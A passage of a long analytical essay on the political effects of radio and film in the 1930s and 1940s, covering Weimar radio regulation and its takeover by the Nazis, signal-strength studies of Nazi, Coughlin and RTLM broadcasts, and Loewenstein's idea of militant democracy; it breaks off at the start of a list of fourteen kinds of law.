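The BBC seems to have worked by coordinating people who were already fighting. After its news bulletins it read out phrases such as "The hen laid an egg", which told particular partisan groups about air-drops and operations. Only recent reception mattered, which fits instructions better than slow persuasion. Fascist radio and the Allied stations inside Italy, which mainly broadcast propaganda, had no detectable effect. Towns with better BBC reception did not vote differently in 1946.

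In Germany itself, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2020), in *Bombs, Broadcasts and Resistance*, studied treason trials in 1943 and 1944 and the bombing of more than 900 towns and cities. Doubling the weight of bombs on a town raised the number of resistance cases by 4.8%, and the effect was stronger where people could receive the BBC well. They estimate that if reception had been one standard deviation better, the Allies could have produced the same amount of opposition with 25% less bombing. Radio had a "rather limited" effect on its own and added most where the Allies were already bombing. They suggest that honest reports of German defeats became more convincing once bombers were overhead. None of this opposition came close to toppling the regime.

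Television from a richer neighbour may even have helped a dictatorship. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) used a survey of 3,564 East Germans, mostly in their teens and twenties, that a state research institute carried out between November 1988 and February 1989. Hills and distance kept West German television out of most of the Dresden district, where 64% of respondents never watched it, compared with 2% in the seven other districts surveyed. The study treated the district people lived in as a near-random influence on whether they watched. Among people who watched only because they could receive the signal, West German television raised support for the East German regime by 11–15%.

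The study's main explanation is escapism. Viewers were more satisfied with their free time, which made life under the regime more bearable. The estimate depends on Dresden being otherwise similar to the rest of the country. It was similar on most social measures and in how it voted in 1946, but it is only one district. Young people answering a state survey may also have hidden their views, though this would bias the result only if those in Dresden did so more or less than others.

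Less than a year later the regime collapsed. Kern matched counties that had West German television with similar ones that did not and found no evidence for the common belief that it helped the 1989 protests spread (The Monkey Cage, 2011). Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern, in *How did West German TV affect East German protests*, also found no evidence that it played an important part. Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff, in *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, studied the uprising of June 1953, which both sides in the Cold War attributed to RIAS, the American station in Berlin. They found no link between the station's signal strength and where protests broke out, and they think social ties mattered more.

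These designs compare one place with another, so they miss anything that affected the whole country. On the night of 9 November 1989, West German news reported that the border was open before East German guards had orders to open it, and crowds then gathered in East Berlin and forced the crossings open. A comparison of counties in October would not pick that up. People in Dresden could also hear news from friends or on the radio.

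Foreign radio did seem to matter once voters had a choice. Garcia-Arenas found that Radio Liberty, the American station aimed at the Soviet Union, helped Yeltsin and hurt the communists in Russia's 1991 presidential election. By then the Soviet government had allowed competitive elections. Outside broadcasts could help people who were already organised or already had a vote, but there is little evidence that they brought down a dictatorship still willing to use force.

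### Whether alliances count as adaptation

Defenders of the hopeful reading can reply that the armies were products of democratic institutions. The British Parliament forced Neville Chamberlain out in May 1940 after a failed campaign in Norway, and Churchill replaced him. Congress approved large-scale aid to Britain in March 1941, before the United States entered the war. British voters removed Churchill in July 1945, while Britain was still at war with Japan. On this view, Harari's explanation of the Cold War also holds for the Second World War, and democracies won partly because they could change leaders, raise money by consent and keep allies.

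This argument is partly right, but it gives democracies too much credit. The Soviet Union, a dictatorship with its own system of radio control, did most of the land fighting against Germany. The United States entered the war only after Japan attacked it and Germany declared war on it. The democracies' alliances also protected their members more than they threatened dictators. Salazar's Portugal was a founding member of NATO in 1949, and from 1953 Franco let the United States build military bases in Spain.

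The reply also depends on someone outside being strong enough to win. Germany, Italy and Japan attacked countries that together had far more people and industry than they did. A more cautious Hitler might have ruled for as long as Franco, and a regime with no stronger enemy might not have fallen at all. A government with a long lead in military AI could have no stronger enemy. The Soviet Union fell without being invaded, but it lasted 74 years, and for the last 42 no enemy could invade it without risking nuclear war. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964, and its Communist Party has ruled for 77 years.

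## How Weimar radio regulation passed to the Nazis

The hopeful reading leaves out the possibility that regulators do harm. Officials of the Weimar Republic put radio under state supervision to protect democracy, and in January 1933 Hitler's government took over that supervision with the rest of the state. The historian Heidi Tworek (2019), in *A Lesson From 1930s Germany*, writes that state control "unintentionally laid the groundwork for the Nazi propaganda machine". She was addressing governments that were then drafting laws on social media.

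### Unpolitical radio, 1923 to 1928

Private investors held shares in the nine regional broadcasting companies, while the postal ministry issued the licences and owned the transmitters. At first each company chose its own programmes, mostly concerts, plays, lectures, sport and weather.

Hans Bredow, an engineer who had run the radio firm Telefunken, oversaw the companies from the postal ministry. He wanted radio to offer as much to the simplest tastes as to the most demanding, according to German History in Documents and Images. Tworek adds that he hoped education and entertainment would bring Germans together after a lost war. He also feared that politics on the air would inflame an unstable country.

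A few stations tried political news in their first year, but within months a single news company, Dradag, was producing all of it. In the election campaign of May 1924 Dradag gave five parties 15 minutes each. Later that year the interior minister, Karl Jarres, warned against uncontrolled political influence on the masses. Before the better-known reform of 1926, the state took a majority stake in Dradag and obliged its editors to follow the government's official positions.

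That reform forbade political broadcasts, especially partisan ones, and set up what Schirn's *Listening to the Most Delightful Things* calls a multilayered system of control. Bredow became broadcasting commissioner and chaired the board of a national holding company, through which the postal ministry controlled the regional broadcasting companies. The interior ministry supervised the news. Each regional company also had a monitoring committee, with members from the national and state governments.

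*Breaking News*, Nelson's review of Tworek's book on German news agencies, reports Tworek's argument that this division of oversight between two ministries made radio exceptionally easy for the Nazis to control. Both ministers sat in the same cabinet, so the division gave no protection against the cabinet itself. The only overseers from outside the cabinet were the state governments' committee members.

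For a while the rules kept politics off the air. Between 1926 and 1928 the few officials who spoke on the radio did so on occasions such as constitution celebrations, and stations carried no campaign material in the 1928 election.

### Radio in defence of the republic, 1929 to 1932

The government abandoned neutrality on the radio in 1929. The Nazis and other right-wing parties had forced a referendum against the Young Plan, a new schedule for the reparations Germany owed under the Treaty of Versailles, and ministers used the radio to campaign against the referendum. Carl Severing, the Social Democratic interior minister, told listeners that its methods undermined "the moral foundations of democracy". The referendum failed because too few people voted. Pro-government talks and news became more common on the air in the following years.

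Adena and colleagues listed politicians' radio appearances from 1923 onwards and described who received airtime in each campaign:

| Campaign | Who was on the air |
|---|---|
| Parliament, May 1924 | Five parties, 15 minutes each |
| Parliament, December 1924 | No candidates |
| President, 1925 | Paul von Hindenburg and Wilhelm Marx, but not the Communist Ernst Thälmann |
| Parliament, May 1928 | No campaign broadcasts |
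| Parliament, September 1930 | All major parties except the Nazis and the Communists |
| President, spring 1932 | Only Hindenburg, the incumbent, who was running against Hitler |
| Parliament, July 1932 | Government 16 times, Nazis 3 times, some other opposition parties; no Communists |
| Parliament, November 1932 | Chancellor 9 times, other government speakers 8 times; no Nazis |
| Parliament, March 1933 | Nazis 28 times, their coalition partner 12 times; no other party |

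The Nazis appeared on the radio three times in 1932, all in June, with two talks by Gregor Strasser and one by Goebbels. Hindenburg had just appointed a new chancellor, the conservative Franz von Papen, who had no majority in parliament and wanted closer ties with the Nazis. Papen gave up on closer ties before the November campaign, and the Nazis were off the air again. Adena and colleagues estimate that radio lost the Nazis some votes while their opponents controlled it, so keeping them off the air may have worked in the short run.

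Papen also centralised radio in the second half of 1932. His government nationalised the regional companies, abolished the monitoring committees and put the whole system under the interior ministry. The interior minister, Wilhelm von Gayl, ordered every station to carry a daily "Government Hour", in which ministers gave supposedly unpolitical talks in support of government policy.

Tworek attributes the reforms of both 1926 and 1932 to Bredow and others, and says Bredow believed more state direction would save democracy. That motive fits 1926 better than 1932. Schirn's essay traces the calls for central control mainly to opponents of the republic, and Papen himself did not support it. In July 1932, the month of his radio guidelines, he removed Prussia's government and took power there himself "with practically dictatorial powers", as the Evening Post's *Von Papen's New Role* (1932) reported.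 According to Wilke, he also relieved Kurt Häntzschel of his duties. Häntzschel was the liberal civil servant responsible for press, radio and film at the interior ministry.

Hitler thus inherited a system built partly by democrats and partly by a chancellor who wanted to be rid of parliamentary government, so the final tightening of controls was not a well-meant mistake. Tworek's thesis is still useful in a modified form: democrats built controls that a less democratic successor could tighten, and a dictator took over the result.

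The news service shows the same continuity. Hans Fritzsche, a journalist from the nationalist politician Alfred Hugenberg's media business, took charge of it in 1932. The next year he moved with the service into Goebbels's ministry, and he became Germany's most important radio commentator of the war (Bonacker 2007, *Goebbels' Mann beim Radio*).

### The handover in 1933

Capture means that a ruler or party gains control of a body meant to be independent of it, but German radio had little independence left by January 1933. When Hitler became chancellor on 30 January, the Nazi Wilhelm Frick became interior minister, and the stations were already under his ministry. The new government could therefore go on the air without a law, a vote or a court ruling.

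Bredow resigned the next day, according to *The Savior of the Nation* (Tworek, 2015). In the five-week election campaign that followed, the Nazis kept every other party off the air, as the republic had done to them, except their coalition partner, Hugenberg's German National People's Party. In the edited diary he later published, Goebbels wrote that the campaign would be easy because "Radio and press are at our disposal".

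Replacing the staff took longer. In June 1933 the theatre director Horst Dressler-Andress took over the propaganda ministry's radio department, which had only five staff, according to Studienkreis Rundfunk und Geschichte's *Mitteilungen* (1980). An office that small presumably depended on the organisation that Weimar and Papen had left behind.

The regime arrested several of radio's former managers that summer. In September the Evening Star's *Nazi Germany* (1933) reported the arrest of the head of the West German company and the suicide of one of Berlin's broadcasting chiefs. Suwelack, in a bachelor's thesis, reports that Bredow wrote to Hitler asking him to free his colleagues or let him share their fate, and that Bredow spent 16 months in custody. The arrests count somewhat against the picture of radio as a ready instrument, because although the Nazis could use the organisation straight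 away, they did not trust the people who had run it.

### Goebbels's claim about radio and the aeroplane

Tworek thinks the aeroplane helped the Nazis to win power and radio helped them to keep it. In her view, the many people who cite Goebbels's remark of August 1933 about the radio and the aeroplane as evidence that radio brought Hitler to power misread him. When Hitler ran for president in 1932, he flew to several places a day, and stepping out of an aeroplane made him look strong and modern. He lost, but flying let him reach crowds that he could not reach by radio.

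Her reading fits the events better than it fits the speech. Goebbels did not give the two machines separate roles, and in the next sentence he repeated that the revolution could not have taken the form it did without both. But he also said that the Nazis had spent the time before 30 January winning power. They had been on the radio four times by then, so by his own dating radio can have contributed very little to winning it.

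Goebbels was more credible about Weimar's habits. He mocked the republic for leaving radio to technical and administrative experts and using it for party purposes only in crises, which roughly matches the record up to 1929. He also complained that boards, commissions and committees "only get in the way", and promised to replace them with the leadership principle, under which one person commands and answers for the result. He had reason to caricature his predecessors, but he did regard shared control as an obstacle, and Papen had already removed some of it.

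### Whether private radio would have resisted

Private radio stations might have been harder to take over than state-controlled ones, and Germany's large private media business offers a comparison. *Policy Lessons from Five Historical Patterns in Information Manipulation* (Tworek, 2020) describes how Hugenberg, a former industrial manager, bought a major newspaper publisher in 1916 and the film company Ufa, with its cinema newsreels, in 1927. He also owned paper companies, an advertising agency and the news agency Telegraph Union, whose losses were covered by profits elsewhere. His companies subsidised struggling provincial papers if they subscribed to Telegraph Union, so many supposedly nonpartisan papers printed nationalist news, often without realising it.

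Tworek argues that Hugenberg's media damaged the republic's shared supply of news and helped create the conditions for the Nazis' rise. They did not win elections for Hugenberg, whose own party lost about half its vote between 1928 and 1933. When Hitler formed his government, Hugenberg joined it as a minister. Private ownership did not make these media independent of the new regime, because their owner had chosen to support it. Ufa remained largely in private hands until 1937, and its newsreels served the regime long before the state bought it.

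But private owners could resist a government that obeyed the law. In December 1929 the Prussian interior ministry stopped giving official news to three of Hugenberg's papers because they had attacked the state. Hugenberg's side went to court, and the papers began receiving the news again in 1932. Legal challenges did not work for long against Hitler's government.

Germany had two main news agencies, Wolff and Telegraph Union. Wolff had long been semi-official, and in the early 1930s Weimar officials turned it into a government agency to counter Telegraph Union, which was private. The Nazis merged them into a single state bureau. Nelson reports Tworek's view that nationalising Wolff prepared it for a totalitarian takeover. That is plausible, but Telegraph Union ended up in the same bureau without being nationalised first.

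The Nazis took over other institutions quickly too. Time's *Nazi Notes* reported that during the election campaign the new government had replaced 24 provincial governors and police chiefs in Prussia, which made up nearly two-thirds of Germany. By the summer the Nazis had abolished the trade unions and put their own people in charge of local government. Adena and colleagues also date the closure of the independent newspapers to that period, although the liberal *Frankfurter Zeitung* stayed in print under supervision until 1943. The Nazis took longest to consolidate their power over the judiciary, roughly another year and a half. Private radio stations would probably have lasted weeks or months at most against a government that controlled the police.

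Even a few weeks of independent broadcasting could have mattered in February 1933. The Social Democrats' newspaper *Vorwärts* kept appearing, with interruptions, until the Reichstag fire at the end of the month, while their politicians had no access to radio. If opposition parties or independent companies had run stations, some would probably have carried the other side of the campaign for about as long. The government won just under 52% of the vote in the March election, and Adena and colleagues put the effect of Nazi radio at a few percentage points, so a fairer campaign might have denied Hitler his majority. He might still have gained dictatorial powers, because the Enabling Act of March 1933 required two-thirds of parliament, which he obtained by arresting Communist deputies and winning over the Catholic Centre Party.

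Private radio would also have had drawbacks before 1933. In the United States, the private network CBS carried the political sermons of Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in Michigan, from 1930. CBS dropped him when he refused to submit his scripts in advance, but enough local stations took him on that he sometimes reached as many as 30 million listeners. He turned against President Franklin Roosevelt and later broadcast antisemitic conspiracy theories, until the Catholic bishops ordered him to stop in 1942. The party linked to his movement did badly at the polls. An open market in Weimar airtime would probably have put Hitler on the radio years earlier, perhaps through stations that Hugenberg owned. State control delayed the Nazis' access to radio, but it also let them take over the whole system at once.

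Tworek's comparative work also suggests that regulation cannot be the main explanation. She found that American, British and German radio institutions were surprisingly similar in the 1920s, and that political and cultural factors then sent them in different directions. British ministers could also interfere with what the BBC broadcast, so the big difference between London and Berlin in 1933 was who held office. Tworek agrees that blaming the Nazis' rise on media strategies would be an extreme oversimplification, and she points to the Depression, the lost war and scheming among the elite. Her thesis explains how fast control of radio changed hands much better than it explains why democracy fell.

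### Who inherits a control

A government that creates a power for good reasons cannot choose who will hold it next. Tworek asks readers to imagine a law on removing hate speech first under Emmanuel Macron and then under Marine Le Pen. She makes the same point about a proposed European rule on terrorist content that left each country, including Viktor Orbán's Hungary, to define terrorism. A power to direct what AI systems will say or do for people raises the same problem.

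Some powers are more useful to a bad successor than others. The interior ministry of 1932 could decide what every station broadcast, and a new minister could use that power on his first day. A rule that newspapers must publish their owners' names would have been of little use to Frick. Singapore's 2019 law is closer to the ministry's power over radio. It lets the government order platforms to remove statements it considers false and against the public interest, and it does not define a false statement.

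Another weakness of Weimar's controls was that they kept extremist parties outside government off the air but placed no limit on the government itself. Hindenburg had exclusive use of radio in the spring of 1932 because he was seen as the man who could stop Hitler. Ten months later he appointed Hitler chancellor. In most of the interwar democracies that collapsed from within, the people who ended democracy were likewise already in office or close to it.

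Tworek wants to "democracy-proof" regulation by creating institutions that always include civil society, and she would rather begin with rules on transparency than rules on content. Aufermann and Schlie (1979) report that West Germany's constitutional court took a similar line in 1961, when it ruled that broadcasting must not be handed to the state or to any one social group. But the shared control that could slow down Frick would also have made it harder for Severing to use the radio against the referendum in 1929.

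## How much radio and film changed votes and behaviour

All the arguments so far depend on how strongly radio and film influenced people. If broadcasts hardly changed anyone's mind, neither dictators who controlled the stations nor democracies that regulated them gained much by it. But if broadcasts could sway a whole country, it mattered a great deal that Hitler's ministers controlled the transmitters in February 1933.

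Early research suggested weak effects. Paul Lazarsfeld, a refugee scholar who had watched Hitler's apparent success with propaganda, surveyed voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential campaign. He found that the campaign mostly activated loyalties people already had, and for decades most researchers believed that the media had "minimal effects". *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) argues that an American presidential race is one of the least likely places to find a strong effect, because two well-funded sides cancel each other out. Better evidence has since come from Germany in the 1930s, Rwanda in 1994, and one American broadcaster whose opponents found him hard to answer.

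### How researchers isolate the effect of a signal

Comparing radio owners with everyone else is a poor way to measure radio's effect, because owners in the 1930s were richer and more urban and already voted differently. Researchers therefore compare places by signal strength. They predict the signal in every town with a program called the Irregular Terrain Model, using each transmitter's position, frequency and power and a map of the land. A hill can leave one village without reception while a similar village nearby has a clear signal. Because politics didn't determine where the hill is, the two villages make a natural experiment.

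Broadcasters put transmitters where they wanted an audience, so researchers have to control for distance from the transmitter and for altitude before they can compare villages fairly. The remaining variation in reception comes mostly from whether high ground happens to stand between a village and the transmitter.

Much of Germany is too flat to rely on terrain alone for differences in radio reception, so Adena and colleagues also used distance from the transmitter, which often means distance from a big city. To account for this, they compared districts within the same electoral region and adjusted for population, religion, occupation, unemployment, distance to the nearest large town and how each district had voted in 1924. They also tested whether signal strength was related to election results from before radio turned political, when it should have had no effect. Of 120 comparisons, 10 were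 significant at the 10% level, and chance alone would produce about 12.

The study's best check compares elections before and after the Nazis took control of radio in 1933. Stronger signal predicts slower growth in the Nazi vote in 1930, when the stations were hostile to the party, and faster growth in March 1933, when the Nazis ran them. To explain both results, a hidden difference between districts with good and poor reception would have had to reverse its effect around the time Hitler took office. Some of the reversal could be catching up, since the Nazis had more voters left to win in districts where they had lagged, but the timing fits the change of control well.

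### Radio and the Nazi vote

Adena and colleagues applied the method to 958 districts and the five parliamentary elections from May 1928 to March 1933. They used counts of radio subscriptions to estimate how many people were likely to be listening at a given signal strength. Subscriptions rose with signal strength between two thresholds. Below the lower one, a better signal brought no new subscribers, and above the upper one, everyone who wanted a set could already hear well.

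They then estimated how much each extra percentage point of households with radio changed the Nazis' gain since the previous election. They multiplied that by the average share of households with radio to get the total effect, then subtracted this effect to get the result they would expect without radio.

| | September 1930 | March 1933 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had the airtime | The government and most other parties, but no Nazis | The Nazis and their coalition partner |
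| Effect on the Nazi vote per point of radio households | −0.217 points | +0.128 points |
| Average predicted share of households with radio | 18.76% | 22.83% |
| Total effect on the Nazi vote | −4.1 points | +2.9 points |
| Actual Nazi vote | 18.2% | 43.9% |
| Estimated Nazi vote without radio | 22.3% | 41.0% |

The last row is an extrapolation, because no German district was without radio in 1931. Even the least-connected one had more than four subscriptions per 100 households.

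The republic gave a party one seat for every 60,000 votes, so these gaps can be converted into seats. In 1930 about 35 million people cast valid votes, so another 4.1% would have been about 1.4 million votes, or 24 seats. The Nazis would have had about 131 seats instead of 107, not far behind the Social Democrats' 143. Adena and colleagues suggest that this could have improved the Nazis' bargaining position over the chancellorship as early as 1930. That seems to overstate how much votes counted, because Hindenburg refused to make Hitler chancellor in August 1932, when the Nazis were already the largest party with 37% of the vote.

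In March 1933 the gap amounted to roughly 19 seats. The Nazis and their Nationalist partners won 340 of the 647 seats, so without those 19 they would have had 321, three short of a majority. But the 81 Communist deputies were under arrest or in hiding, so the coalition could still have outvoted all the other deputies who were able to attend. The Enabling Act passed by 444 votes to 94, and would still have had two-thirds of the votes cast if all 19 seats had gone to its opponents.

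The 1933 estimate of 2.9 points also combines two changes, because the Nazis gained access to radio in the same week that their opponents lost it. The data cannot show how much each change contributed. Five weeks of Nazi radio reversed the advantage the republic's governments had built over more than three years, and accounted for about a quarter of the Nazis' gains between November 1932 and March 1933.

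Radio seems to have had a larger effect on party membership. It had no detectable effect on who joined the Nazis in 1932, but Adena and colleagues estimate that it persuaded 58% of those who joined between February and May 1933. "Persuaded" may be too strong, because joining a party that has just taken over the government can advance a career, and listeners who heard only one party on the radio also learned who was now in charge.

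### Hitler's speeches

Before 1933 Hitler relied on speeches because radio stations would not broadcast him. Selb and Munzert counted 455 public appearances between March 1927 and March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. They compared the change in the Nazi vote in counties he visited with the change in unvisited counties that had looked equally likely to get a visit, judging by the size of the electorate, earlier results, nearby airfields and other factors. A county counted as visited if its centre lay within 10 kilometres of a speech. They left out counties whose centres were 10 to 20 kilometres away, in case people there had travelled to the speech or heard about it from neighbours.

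Most of the estimated effects of Hitler's visits on the Nazi vote were smaller than one percentage point of the electorate, and hardly any differed reliably from zero. Before the 1930 election, his visits lowered turnout by 2.4 points, perhaps because Nazi violence around the events frightened opponents away from the polls.

The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932. Hindenburg, who barely campaigned, had cut the campaign to six days. Hitler toured by aeroplane for the first time and gave 21 speeches that week, as many as five in a day. The speeches won him votes, but far too few to beat Hindenburg. Researchers would expect to find an effect in a campaign this short, intense and one-sided.

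These results weaken Tworek's suggestion that the aeroplane helped the Nazis win power, at least if it helped by bringing Hitler to more crowds. It could also have helped by making him look modern to people who only read about the flights. A comparison between counties would miss that effect, because newspapers reached both the counties he visited and those he didn't. Selb and Munzert doubt that this matters much, since the Nazis' own national paper had a small circulation and much of the other press was local.

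### Father Coughlin

Charles Coughlin, the American radio priest, had to compete with a president who was also good at radio. By the 1936 presidential election he had turned against Franklin Roosevelt. *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang, 2021) used differences in signal strength to study his influence on that election. Roosevelt did worse where people could hear Coughlin better, and the effect was larger among Catholics and outlasted the broadcasts. *Tianyi Wang*, a Sciencenews.dk profile that summarises an earlier version of the research, puts the loss at about two points for a one-standard-deviation improvement in reception, roughly the gap between an average place and a well-served one. Roosevelt still won about 61% of the vote and all but two states.

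Researchers compare such cases by calculating a persuasion rate. Of the people in an audience who would not otherwise have acted as a message urges, this is the share who do so because of it. Researchers divide the change in the share of people who act by the change in the share who hear the message, then divide the result by the share who would not have acted without it. Suppose a broadcast reaches ten more people in every hundred, one more in every hundred votes as it urges, and half the population would have voted that way regardless. The persuasion rate is then one-tenth divided by one-half, or 20%.

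| Message | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| German radio, 1930: don't vote for the extremist parties | 36.8% |
| Nazi radio, March 1933: vote for the Nazis | 9.8% |
| Coughlin, 1936: vote against Roosevelt | about 28% |
| Fox News, a conservative American television channel | 11–12% |
| *The Washington Post* | 20% |
| Independent Russian television, 1999: don't vote for the government party | 65% |

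The rate for Coughlin comes from Wang's interview on the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, and Adena and colleagues report most of the others. The German rates assume that four voters listened to each subscribed radio set. If fewer did, the rates would be higher.

The three highest rates are all for messages against a party or candidate. Adena and colleagues point out that it is easier to turn voters against a party than to win them over to one, because voters who turn against a party can either choose another or stay at home. They also partly attribute the relatively weak effect of Nazi radio in 1933 to the campaign being short and aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio.

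A medium can therefore have a high persuasion rate and still change the result only slightly. On these figures, German radio was unusually persuasive in 1930, but fewer than one household in five had a set. By the time most households had one, Germany no longer held competitive elections in which to measure radio's effect.

### Denunciations, deportations and backlash

Adena and colleagues studied how ordinary Germans treated their Jewish neighbours in the later 1930s. They counted the antisemitic letters that readers sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* from 1935 to 1938, and the number of Jews deported from each city up to 1942. They argue that before mass deportation became systematic, the number deported depended heavily on local hostility, because most Gestapo cases against Jews started with a denunciation by non-Jewish locals.

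A one-standard-deviation stronger signal in 1937 led to 21% more deportations, from an average of 11.7 people per city, and 22% more letters. It had no reliable effect on attacks on synagogues in November 1938. This may be because, as historians suggest, party officials organised those attacks regardless of public opinion.

Radio's effect differed greatly between cities. Adena and colleagues measured long-standing antisemitism by whether a city had a pogrom during the Black Death, when townspeople in many places murdered Jews whom they blamed for the plague. In cities that had one, radio's effect was 2.6 to 3.8 times as large as in the average city. In cities that had a medieval Jewish community but no pogrom, a stronger signal led to 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters. They suggest that people who knew the propaganda was false thought worse of the regime for broadcasting it, and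 may have become more willing to hide Jews.

The backlash helps show how radio worked. Propaganda can change what people believe, or it can signal to those who already hate a group that nobody will punish them for acting on it. That signal might have no effect in a tolerant city, but it should not make people there behave better, so some listeners must have been reacting to the content. A massacre in 1349 is a distant proxy for attitudes in 1937, though, and other differences between the cities could be involved. At least the main pattern has other support. Radio also had a larger effect where an extreme nationalist party won more votes in 1924, and where landholding was more unequal in 1895. Adena and colleagues take that inequality as a sign of anxiety and discontent.

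### Rwanda and its critics

The method suits Rwanda's hills better than Germany's plains. From April to July 1994, extremists from the Hutu majority who had taken over the government organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Their main broadcaster, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), called Tutsis cockroaches, urged listeners to kill them, and sometimes told killers where to find particular people. An international tribunal later convicted its founders.

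Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, predicted RTLM's reception in 1,065 villages and compared villages within the same commune, a small administrative area. He measured participation by the number of people local courts later prosecuted for violence, which was 62–69% higher in villages with full coverage than in villages with none. Better reception of Radio Rwanda, the state station, which carried much less extreme material, had no effect, so the result does not seem to come from access to radio in general.

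Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators nationwide to RTLM, or roughly 10% of the total. The station accounted for 29% of the perpetrators who were militia members or other organisers, but only 6.5% of those who were ordinary civilians. Most of the militia effect appeared in villages near those with reception, which suggests that men who heard the station recruited others. The broadcasts had less effect where more people had been to primary school, which he suggests is because people who could read had access to less extreme newspapers.

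Gordon Danning, a researcher at an American free-speech organisation, disputes this. *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning 2018) argues that reception is a poor measure of who listened. In the median village the signal covered only a tenth of the land, but Rwandans often listened in groups and could walk to where the signal was good. In FIRE's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, he cites a militia member who spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard. Danning also found that reception adds almost nothing to predictions of which villages had more perpetrators.

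The objection about listening is fair, but if people in villages counted as having no signal also heard RTLM, the measured gap between covered and uncovered villages would normally be too small, and 10% would probably be an underestimate. The prediction test is also weaker than it looks. Yanagizawa-Drott's model already includes the commune, which alone explains 72% of the variation in reception, so adding reception could improve its predictions only slightly even if the broadcasts had a real effect.

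A more serious doubt concerns what the 10% means. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed more than 200 perpetrators, and most told him that radio was not the main reason they joined in. He concluded that it spurred on some hardliners, who then recruited their neighbours face to face. That agrees quite well with Yanagizawa-Drott's own numbers. But Straus also thinks the broadcasts mattered only because a war and a campaign of killing were already under way. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011) points out that comparing villages cannot disprove this, because they were all in the same country during the same genocide.

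### Film

Film is harder to study in this way because hills don't block it as they block radio signals. The US Army, however, could decide who saw a film. During the Second World War it showed recruits *Why We Fight*, a documentary series that the director Frank Capra made to explain the war. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield tested the films for the Army and published the results in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949). Some companies of soldiers watched *The Battle of Britain* and others did not, and all of them later filled in what looked like a general opinion survey.

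The film taught the men facts, and 78% of those who had seen it knew why the Germans had failed to destroy British aircraft on the ground, compared with 21% of those who had not. It had less effect on opinions about the points it argued directly, and almost none on willingness to fight, which the Army cared about most. After nine weeks the men had forgotten roughly half of the facts, although some of their opinions had moved further in the film's direction.

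Hovland and his colleagues also ran an experiment with radio talks arguing that the war against Japan would be long. One version gave only the arguments for this view, and another also mentioned the arguments against it. The two versions worked about equally well overall, but the one-sided talk worked better on men who already agreed and the two-sided talk worked better on men who did not. A dictator who controls every station could also air the other side's arguments, but dictators have rarely wanted to.

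Desmond Ang's *The Birth of a Nation: Media and Racial Hate* (2023) found far larger effects for D. W. Griffith's 1915 feature film, which glorified the Ku Klux Klan. The film toured the United States for about five years, reaching different counties at different times. Ang found that lynchings and race riots rose to roughly five times their usual rate in the month after it arrived, and that counties on the tour had more Klan support in the 1920s. Promoters may have chosen places where the film would be popular, so Ang based the Klan estimate on which counties had suitable theatres before its release.

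The two results can be reconciled because the Army measured the average opinion of thousands of men, whereas Ang measured rare crimes that a few dozen people could commit. A film can leave most of its audience unchanged and still incite a mob, much as RTLM had its largest effect on the militias.

### What comparisons between places miss

Together, these studies suggest that radio and film had modest effects on average, and fairly consistently larger effects on people already inclined to agree. The evidence that propaganda works better when rivals are silent is weaker. Hitler's speeches had a clear effect only when his opponent hardly campaigned, and German radio moved votes towards whichever side controlled it while the other was shut out. But nobody has measured what effect the same stations would have had if airtime had been shared equally, and Coughlin had a large effect while his opponents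 were free to answer.

Like the studies of West German television, these radio studies cannot detect effects that were the same across the whole country. If Nazi control of radio discouraged opponents everywhere, including those who only heard about it from others, the estimates would miss that. They would also miss any effect of newsreels that played in every district. The estimates could therefore be too low, possibly by a lot. They could also be too high as a guide to the whole country, because opponents might have worked harder in the places where radio was hurting them.

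These studies also measure the behaviour of large groups, such as voters, new party members and letter-writers, but a few men made some of the most important decisions. Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor less than three months after an election in which the Nazi vote had fallen from 37.3% to 33.1%. Maps of signal strength cannot show whether propaganda influenced Hindenburg and his advisers, or later the judges, generals and police officers who had to decide whether to obey. A Soviet official who learned from the radio during the purges whom to treat as an enemy could act on the broadcast without being persuaded of anything.

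## Whether laws against anti-democratic movements worked

Propaganda worked best on people who were already sympathetic to it, so a democracy might protect itself better by restricting extremist movements than by regulating broadcasts. By 1937 most of Europe's remaining democracies had banned party uniforms and private armies, and a few had banned whole parties. The doctrine behind these laws, named "militant democracy" that year, holds that a democracy may restrict the rights of movements that aim to abolish it.

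### Loewenstein's argument

Karl Loewenstein, a German public lawyer who had fled the Nazis and taught at Amherst College, coined the term "militant democracy". Loewenstein (1937) argued in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* that fascism was a technique for winning power and had no real ideology. Fascists stirred up emotion by repeating simple slogans, blaming scapegoats such as Jews and bankers, and marching in uniform. A party army frightened ordinary citizens and bound its members together more tightly than a normal party could.

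Democracies had laws against the secret societies of earlier revolutionaries, but they were not prepared for a movement that wanted as much publicity as possible and claimed to obey the law. Free speech, free assembly and seats in parliament let such a movement grow until it could paralyse the state. Loewenstein called the machinery of democracy "the Trojan horse by which the enemy enters the city". Goebbels had called it one of democracy's best jokes that it gave its enemies the means to destroy it, including immunity from prosecution and free travel for Nazi members of parliament (quoted in Wagrandl, 2018, *Militant Democracy in Austria*).

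Loewenstein did not think democracies could respond with emotional propaganda of their own, because constitutional government can appeal only to reason. He would accept legal restrictions instead, "even at the risk and cost of violating fundamental principles". He pointed out that democracies had suspended rights during the First World War without losing them for good.

Loewenstein also anticipated the objection that governments cannot suppress ideas. Germany had outlawed socialist organisations from 1878 to 1890, and the Social Democrats had come back. He replied that socialism was an idea, whereas fascism was only a technique that opponents could defeat once they recognised it. This is the weakest step in his argument, because he himself listed beliefs that fascist movements shared, including antisemitism, hatred of Marxism and faith in a single leader. If people supported fascism partly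 because they held those beliefs, by his own reasoning a ban might only delay it.

### Fourteen kinds of law

Loewenstein (1937), in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II*, surveyed eleven European democracies and sorted their laws into 14 types:

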